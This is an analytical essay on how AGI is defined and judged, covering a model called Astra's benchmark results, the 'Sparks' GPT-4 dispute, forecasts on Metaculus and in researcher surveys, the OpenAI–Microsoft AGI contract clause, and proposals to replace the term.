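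Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attribute such changes to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to get the highest possible score. A score chosen this way reflects the best conditions the developer could find, so customers may get worse performance. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is too small to affect any verdict on AGI, but the same practice could affect the verdict on a model with a lower score.

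Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. By that criterion, Astra still falls short on a test that OpenAI describes it as having saturated. Someone who accepts both scores but counts OpenAI's memory features as part of the system would say that Astra has passed.

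Forrester counts the harness as part of the system, but it mixes up two harnesses. It says that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and wrote its own Python programs during play. ARC Prize observed the programming in a separate setup called PRO-LONG, which lets a model run code. With the Standard harness, Astra could only write notes. In one maze game with PRO-LONG, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added others to handle combat and predict guards' movements.

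ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Forrester's best evidence that Astra can build tools therefore depends on a harness that let it write and run them. This weakens the evidence less than it seems to, because any toolmaker needs a place to work. The evidence shows that Astra can write useful tools when it has the means to run them, but not that it did so in the test that produced the 62.7%.

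### The dispute over "sparks" in GPT-4

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4 that could not take in images. The model could still write code that drew a recognisable unicorn, and it proposed a sensible way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The researchers thought GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

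Aguilera Briones says that people largely agreed on what GPT-4 had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. A supporter could see the stacking answer as common sense about physical objects, while a sceptic could accept the answer and point out that GPT-4 could not remember it the next day.

People agreed much more about GPT-4's answers than about the process that produced them. Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments because the early version of the model was never public. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody outside the company could rule out that it included similar problems.

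Marcus's response to Astra resembles the earlier dispute. A Physics Forums post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes his first reaction: Astra looked "pretty impressive", and several reports suggested a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because Astra writes out rules describing how a game works, and he has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. But he rejected Huang's announcement, telling him it offered "no evidence and no definitions".

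The words "sparks" and "era" both associate a model with AGI without committing the speaker to a standard the model has to meet. "Sparks" suggests only early signs, and an era has no precise first day, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove the speaker wrong.

Aguilera Briones expects such disputes to continue however capable AI becomes. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described some concepts, such as art and democracy, as "essentially contested". Calling something art both describes and praises it, so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether it is art. "Intelligence" is similar in some ways. But this prediction seems too pessimistic for AGI. The disputes last because each new model meets some definitions but not others. If a single system did most jobs, learned new ones as quickly as people do, remembered last month's work and tidied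 strangers' kitchens, few people would care which definition to use.

### Moving the goalposts

Forrester accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts by raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence whenever AI meets it. Raising a standard after it has been met can be dishonest, but it can also correct a mistake.

Suppose a town gives driving licences to anyone who passes a written test, and someone passes by memorising the answers and then crashes. Adding a road test would be a correction, because the town always wanted people who could drive and the written test didn't measure that. If the same person then passed the road test and the town demanded that they win a rally, the town would be evading the result. Most licensed drivers couldn't win a rally, and nobody had thought that doing so was part of being able to drive.

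In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to discuss poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. People were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, because a program had won without it.

ARC Prize's changes so far seem reasonable. In ARC-AGI-3, unlike the original puzzles, the player must explore and work out the goal, which general intelligence plausibly requires and which untrained people managed. The next test could be more questionable, because ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, and open-ended innovation. A person can't redesign their own brain, so making self-improvement a condition of AGI would go beyond the foundation's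 own definition, which requires only skills that humans can acquire. ARC Prize has not proposed doing so.

Forrester mainly criticizes Marcus, who co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. Forrester says Marcus then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Marcus made the bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't. A panel will judge the result.

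The dates don't support Forrester's accusation. Marcus and Brundage made the bet around the start of 2025, months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared and well over a year before Astra, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to avoid admitting that Astra had succeeded. Forrester's point about the tasks' difficulty is stronger, since Marcus and Brundage took them partly from an essay about matching *leading* humans. The result of the bet won't necessarily show whether AGI exists. If Astra scored 100% on the ten-ability test Marcus helped to write and he then insisted on the bet instead, he would be moving the goalposts, but Astra has no published score on that test.

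Standards for AGI can also become easier to meet. Fridman's test of a billion-dollar company was much narrower than most definitions of AGI, and Huang made it easier still by allowing the company to collapse afterwards. Forrester published its criteria a year earlier, so it could not have tailored them to Astra, but a standard published early can still be too low. A stage that requires competence in only one domain, under close supervision, leaves out most of what "general" usually means.

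## How the definition changes the forecast date

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they answer questions that use different definitions of AGI. One forecast that requires a robot has a median of 2030, which is surprisingly earlier than the 2050 median of another that leaves out physical work.

### Two questions on Metaculus

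Metaculus, an online platform that combines the forecasts of its users, has two long-running questions about general AI. It first published the easier one as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and later renamed the target a "weakly general AI system". In the original wording, the system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for text conversation;
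- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking, for example, whether "it" means the jug or the cupboard in "The jug won't fit in the cupboard because it is too tall";
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

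All four should be easy for a typical college-educated person.

The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists four different criteria:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
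- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read, when connected to suitable robot hardware;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each.

Manifold's copy also requires a score of at least 75% in every subject on the exam questions. The version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, from February 2026, has no such minimum. At least some humans must be able to meet each criterion, which is a much looser standard than "a typical college-educated human".

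Both questions require a single unified system. For example, the system should be able to name the parts of the car and report its progress while building it, so a chatbot sold with a separate car-building robot would not count. A company can resolve either question without a demonstration if it states confidently and credibly that its system meets all the criteria.

The median forecasts have moved a lot in a year. The October 2025 figures come from Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the current page for the easier question. The later figures come from Metaculus question lists.

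| Date of the forecasts | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Besides adding a robot task, the harder question drops the Winograd schemas, the SAT and the Atari game, adds the exam and programming tests, and replaces an ordinary Turing test with a two-hour hostile one. The gap between the two forecasts therefore reflects more than the time forecasters think AI needs to learn to use a robot. GPT-4.5 passed as human in five-minute chats, but most of these were small talk, so they are weak evidence of how a model would do against two hours of trick questions.

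The easier question is stricter in one respect, because it rules out systems trained on more than ten SAT exams. A model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen more than that, so a system that could build the Ferrari might still fail the easier question.

Adding criteria also delays the expected date even when none of them is slow on its own. Suppose the two-hour Turing test and the model car each have a 50% chance of being solved by 2029 and a 71% chance by 2031, and the two are independent. The chance that both are solved is then 25% by 2029 and about 50% by 2031. This two-year delay comes from requiring both, so it can't be attributed to the robot alone. To measure the robot's effect, Metaculus would have to ask the same forecasters the harder question with and without the model car.

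The forecasts also have wide ranges around their medians. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. Forecasters therefore gave roughly a 25% chance to a date that had already passed. This can be reasonable because the question resolves to the date when a developer first described the qualifying system, even if the system is judged later. Some forecasters may also have left old predictions in place.

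Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting platform needs criteria that somebody can check, which makes its target narrower than most ideas of AGI. They think this probably makes the dates on such platforms earlier than those in expert surveys. For example, a robot could meet the model car criterion with a single successful demonstration and still be unable to clean a kitchen.

### Every task or every occupation

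A survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, found the largest effect of wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports predictions that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The team asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every *occupation*.

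The researchers gave dates decades apart for when a machine could do every task and when it could do every occupation, and the same gap appeared in two earlier surveys. Yet an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
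|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In both survey questions, researchers were asked to consider "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, such as being allowed to serve on a jury. This doesn't match Sarma and colleagues' description of full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. A deployment requirement would have been a good explanation for the gap between the forecasts, since businesses can take decades to adopt a technology.

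Physical work doesn't explain the gap either, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery just as "every occupation" does. But the word "occupation" may have made the researchers think more about such work.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the other question, researchers predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and predicted its date. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone asked about "every task" without preparation. This seems the more likely of the two explanations, although nobody has tested it by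 changing the order of the questions.

The way Grace and colleagues combined the answers may also exaggerate the gap. They fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. When opinion is split between soon and very late, a small change can move the 50% date a long way. For example, if 52 researchers are certain of 2045 and 48 are certain of 2150, the average reaches 50% in 2045. If three people switch from the early date to the late one, it doesn't reach 50% until 2150. Real opinions are less extreme. The survey's 10% dates were only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, so the two groups gave much more similar answers about the near future than the 69-year gap suggests.

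The format of a question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They asked the other half for its chance of existing within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Two surveys that use different formats could therefore give dates 17 years apart even if their respondents agreed about AI and AGI.

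The survey also contains some evidence that the HLMI date reflects researchers' beliefs better than the date for full automation. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered while they worked in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. The projection is crude because it assumes a constant rate and covers one area at a time.

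HLMI has also changed its meaning between surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which it meant machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, as the definition in the survey by Grace and colleagues requires, so a chart that combines HLMI dates from both surveys compares different things. Sarma and colleagues explain both definitions, but at one point they use the older wording to describe the survey by Grace and colleagues.

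### A panel that left out physical work

If physical tasks were the main reason for late dates, a forecast that excluded them should be early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one that is not. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

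- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same article describes a higher standard, beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

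The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would judge this kind of AGI to exist before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing this century, which has an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50% = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This conversion is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

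The institute also asked what panelists will agree on, which is different from what will exist. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, says the institute had to correct an earlier report that confused the two. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario. But an expert who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would say so would give no chance to a majority saying so. If panelists argued for years about whether a system qualified as AGI, the date of their agreement would be later than the date the system appeared.

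The panel's date is three years later than the date forecast for HLMI in 2023, although HLMI includes all physical work. For a consistent forecaster, leaving out physical work should make the date earlier or leave it unchanged, because machines can't do every task before they can do the non-physical ones. Some other difference must therefore have made the panel's date later. The panel's definition sets the standard at very good professionals and requires a product on the market, but it is more lenient about cost and allows failure on a tenth of the tasks. The definition alone therefore doesn't obviously explain the later date, and the choice of forecasters may matter as much.

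The year of the survey could also affect the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues report some evidence that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 2047 forecast, made in 2023, and the 2050 forecast, made in 2026, were both 24 years out. The pattern isn't reliable, since the 2022 survey put HLMI 37 years away, but it is a reason not to read much into the three-year difference between 2047 and 2050.

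The harder Metaculus question requires a robot, yet its median forecast date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's. Its few tests, which a system may need to pass only once, are much easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job, even though one of the tests is physical.

### How to compare two forecasts

The three definitions differ in almost every respect:

| | First general AI (Metaculus) | HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) |
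|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Conversation, a model car, exam questions, programming | Every task | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Reference human | At least some humans can do it | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional |
| Reliability | One demonstration for the conversation and the car, 90% on the other tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cost | No limit | Less than a person | Up to five times a person |
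| Conditions | A developer has announced it | Science continues without major disruption | On sale, and most panelists agree before 2100 |
| Median | 2030 | 2047 | 2050 |

Before comparing the dates in any two forecasts, a reader can work through the differences in this order:

1. **Tasks.** Check whether one list contains the other. If the shorter list has the later date, the tasks can't be the reason.
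2. **Reference human.** Find out whether the machine has to match an average adult, a typical worker or one of the best.
3. **Reliability.** Separate doing something once from doing it every working day.
4. **Cost.** Note any limit, and whether it includes the robot as well as the computing.
5. **Conditions.** Establish whether the system must exist in a laboratory, be on sale or have changed the economy. Convert conditional forecasts to overall ones where possible, and check who answered, when, and in what format.
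6. **Dates.** Compare the ranges as well as the medians.

Forecast dates aren't comparable unless the definitions behind them can be matched, and even then the forecasters may disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Hadshar describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. At the end, according to Sarma and colleagues, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI.

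## What depends on the word, and proposals to drop it

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and for most of that time its rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The two companies therefore had to agree on who would decide whether it had, and by what test.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". It later said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had "attained AGI". According to VentureBeat, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models but had no claim on the most valuable one. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration of AGI.

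OpenAI's definition for this purpose was nearly the same as its Charter's, but it referred to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular, which ruled out a collection of narrow programs.

The software developer Simon Willison points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that a contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the Charter's. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

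This threshold is sensible as a contract term, because Microsoft would have kept its access until the technology could repay it, but it is a very poor definition of AGI. A narrow program that placed online advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system with every human ability might not if competitors sold something similar for less. The threshold also makes a body irrelevant, since money counts the same whether a robot or a chatbot earns it.

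OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on 28 October that took the final decision away from its board and required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or define AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, which The Decoder reports it had been barred from doing until 2030.

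A verified declaration of AGI would still have been worth a lot of money to OpenAI, because the company would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of its revenue. In a joint statement that Willison dates to 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been reached had not changed. OpenAI (2026) announced replacement terms on 27 April.

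| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
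| Who checks a declaration of AGI | An independent expert panel | Not mentioned |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this that the clause was no longer in effect. According to Siegler, Brockman confirmed at the Astra launch in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* criticises OpenAI for moving from a claim that people could test to "a mood" that they can't. But the dates also weaken the suspicion that Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" to get out of the payments, because he would have needed to do that before April. By September his claim had no known effect on the contract, so no panel would check it.

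The term AGI still matters to how OpenAI governs itself, because the company has to advance its stated mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current description of its governance, does not specify who decides when AGI exists.

### Who gains from declaring or denying AGI

Days before the Astra launch, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" a "very poorly defined term", and that he had been about to call it an "irrelevant marketing term". Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* gives the full remark. He had already called the term "very sloppy" in January 2025, and that summer he told CNBC that it was "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reports in an article on the industry's retreat from AGI.

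The marketing has been useful to OpenAI, however. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, describes AGI as a way to attract investment, sell to businesses and recruit staff. An AI company can use the term this way by claiming that AGI has arrived or that it is close. Claiming that it is close may work better for raising money, since investors can still hope to profit from what comes next. Declaring that AGI has arrived might also bring regulation sooner, and Siegler warns that it could feed the public backlash against AI.

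Microsoft's incentives have changed with its contract. Under the original terms, it had an incentive to deny that a new model was AGI, because it would have lost its rights to that model. Now it has a licence that doesn't depend on AGI and owns a large part of OpenAI, so it would gain from a declaration that raised OpenAI's value.

Chip makers profit as long as AI companies keep expanding, whether or not AGI already exists. Jensen Huang's announcements suit that interest, but he has been frank about how little his definition requires. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as saying that the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building a company like Nvidia are zero.

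Critics have something to lose too. Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that the field's favoured methods have serious flaws, and he would have to retract a good deal if a large language model turned out to be AGI. He called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that most definitions serve the financial interests of the people trying to build AGI, and that the promise of endless abundance helps them avoid accountability.

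Aguilera Briones compares a company that defines AGI and profits from the verdict to a company that writes its own safety standard. The standard might be good, but the public has reason to want someone else to check it.

### The case for dropping the term

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the shared word creates an illusion of agreement and makes choices about what to value look like neutral technical ones. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

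In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will have sudden effects on the economy, because people and businesses are slow to adopt new technology. If they are right, the announcement of AGI gives a government or an employer little reason to change course that day. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft fits this argument well. A declaration of AGI would have had immediate consequences because the two companies had agreed on them in advance. Once they removed those terms, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without contractual consequences.

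Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. She thinks the same limits apply to machines.

Her example shows that a single mind may not be able to excel at everything at once, but most definitions of AGI require less than that. An ordinary adult learns more slowly than a child but can still learn a new card game and plan a holiday. A machine that did both as well as an adult would not have to overcome the conflict between learning and planning.

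*The Relativity of AGI* makes the most technical case against using the word on its own. Its central claim is that generality is a relation between a system and four other things, which it writes as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B).

Here A is the system, T is the set of tasks, μ gives the probability of each task coming up, Π is the scoring method, and B is a budget that limits resources such as computing, time and tool use. Without the last four, the statement "A is AGI" is undefined, just as "Leeds is north" is incomplete until someone adds what it is north of.

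The paper measures generality in two ways: the average score over the tasks, weighted by how likely each is, and the highest score that the system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. An invented example shows how much both measures depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 on every desk task and 10 on every physical task, and the second measure allows failure on 5% of tasks.

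| Share of physical tasks | Average score | Score reached on at least 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 91.6 | 95 |
| 6% | 89.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 10 |

Moving from 4% to 6% barely changes the average but drastically lowers the second score. The paper proves more generally that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Its mathematics applies equally to desk work and physical work, because a system's observations can be text or sensor readings. Anyone who applies the formula has to decide whether to include tasks that need a body.

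The paper also argues that no computable procedure can always correctly certify whether a system is AGI. An expert panel could still gather good evidence about a particular system without such a procedure. Engineers similarly learn a lot about whether software works by testing it, even though no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop running.

### The reply that a vague term can name a real goal

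Many worthwhile goals have no precise boundary. Doctors try to make people healthy although nobody can say exactly where health begins, and they can tell that a patient who has stopped coughing is healthier than before. Researchers can similarly aim for a machine about as versatile as a person and recognise progress, such as better memory or faster learning, while disagreeing about where to draw the line.

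This is a good reply to people who think that a term without an agreed definition can't guide research at all. It also answers part of *The Relativity of AGI*. "Tall" is relative to a comparison group, but people use it successfully because they usually know which group the speaker means. People who use "AGI", however, often mean different groups of tasks and don't notice.

Vagueness does much more harm when someone has to decide whether AGI has been achieved, as with a contract or an announcement that it has arrived. Brockman was describing a goal when he called AGI a "mission concept", and a vague word may be good enough for that. But the statement that the AGI era had begun was a claim about the present, and people needed a definition to judge it.

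Vagueness can also hide a disagreement about what the goal should be. A researcher who wants a machine to do office work and one who wants a household robot could both say they are working on AGI, but they would need different data, equipment and tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues advise naming the specific goal. That would help both researchers, even if they kept the term AGI for what their projects have in common.

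### Possible replacements and how they treat the body

One proposal is to rate systems by level instead of judging only whether they are AGI. The DeepMind levels described earlier do this, and OpenAI has five levels of its own. In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman preferred OpenAI's levels to asking whether a system is AGI, but he admitted that, for each level, you could find people who would call it AGI. Levels show how far a system has come, but people can still disagree about which level counts as AGI.

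Ability profiles preserve more information. A profile with separate rows for touch and movement would show a chatbot's zero in each alongside its high score in mathematics. This works only if the profile's designers include those rows, and *A Definition of AGI* left them out.

A developer could also name the specific capability, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability. Axios summarises OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity threshold as meaning that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's release after concluding that the model might reach this threshold, and then limited the strongest cyber tools to a small group of trusted testers. The term "AGI" changed nothing in the release plan. Someone buying a household robot would learn more from "clears the table in 90 of 100 unfamiliar kitchens" than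 from "AGI".

Lists of capabilities can grow long, though, and they encourage developers to train for each item separately. They also don't show how a system handles a task that nobody thought to list, which is what made generality interesting.

Aguilera Briones would keep the term but fix its meaning before anyone judges a claim. At a product launch, for example, the company would have to declare its definition, then present evidence that its model meets it. In this framework, Aguilera Briones rates definitions on five criteria for how well people could use them to judge claims in public, and also asks who wrote the definition, who benefits, who certifies the result, who outside can verify it, and who may change the definition.

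OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 arrangement would do well on outside verification because of the independent panel. It would do badly on authorship and revision, since two companies with money at stake controlled the terms and replaced them after six months. The public would also find the definition hard to contest, because neither company had put it in its announcements.

| Proposal | What a developer would report | How it handles a body |
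|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | The level reached | Needs a separate level for physical tasks, or the overall level can hide them |
| Ability profile | A score for each ability | Touch and movement become extra rows |
| Named capabilities | What the system can do, where and how often | Requires a body only for capabilities that need one |
| Declared definition | The definition, then the evidence | The claimant has to say whether physical tasks count |

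Replacing "AGI" with another broad term, such as "superhuman adaptable intelligence", would probably restart the dispute, because people would still have to agree on which tasks it covered. In a podcast quoted by Windows Central, Altman suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and next defining superintelligence, as a system better than any person at being president of the United States, running a major company or leading a very large laboratory. People disagree about what makes a good president at least as much as about intelligence, and Altman's examples again leave out physical work, since these jobs consist mostly of decisions and conversation.

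Stating a definition first seems the best rule for anyone who wants to announce AGI, because it takes little effort and would expose this kind of choice between definitions. R&D World reports that earlier in 2026 Brockman said OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, and described a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer. If he meant the same thing in September, a robot's failure to clean a kitchen was irrelevant to his claim. Under OpenAI's Charter, that failure would count against the claim in proportion to the economic value of physical work.
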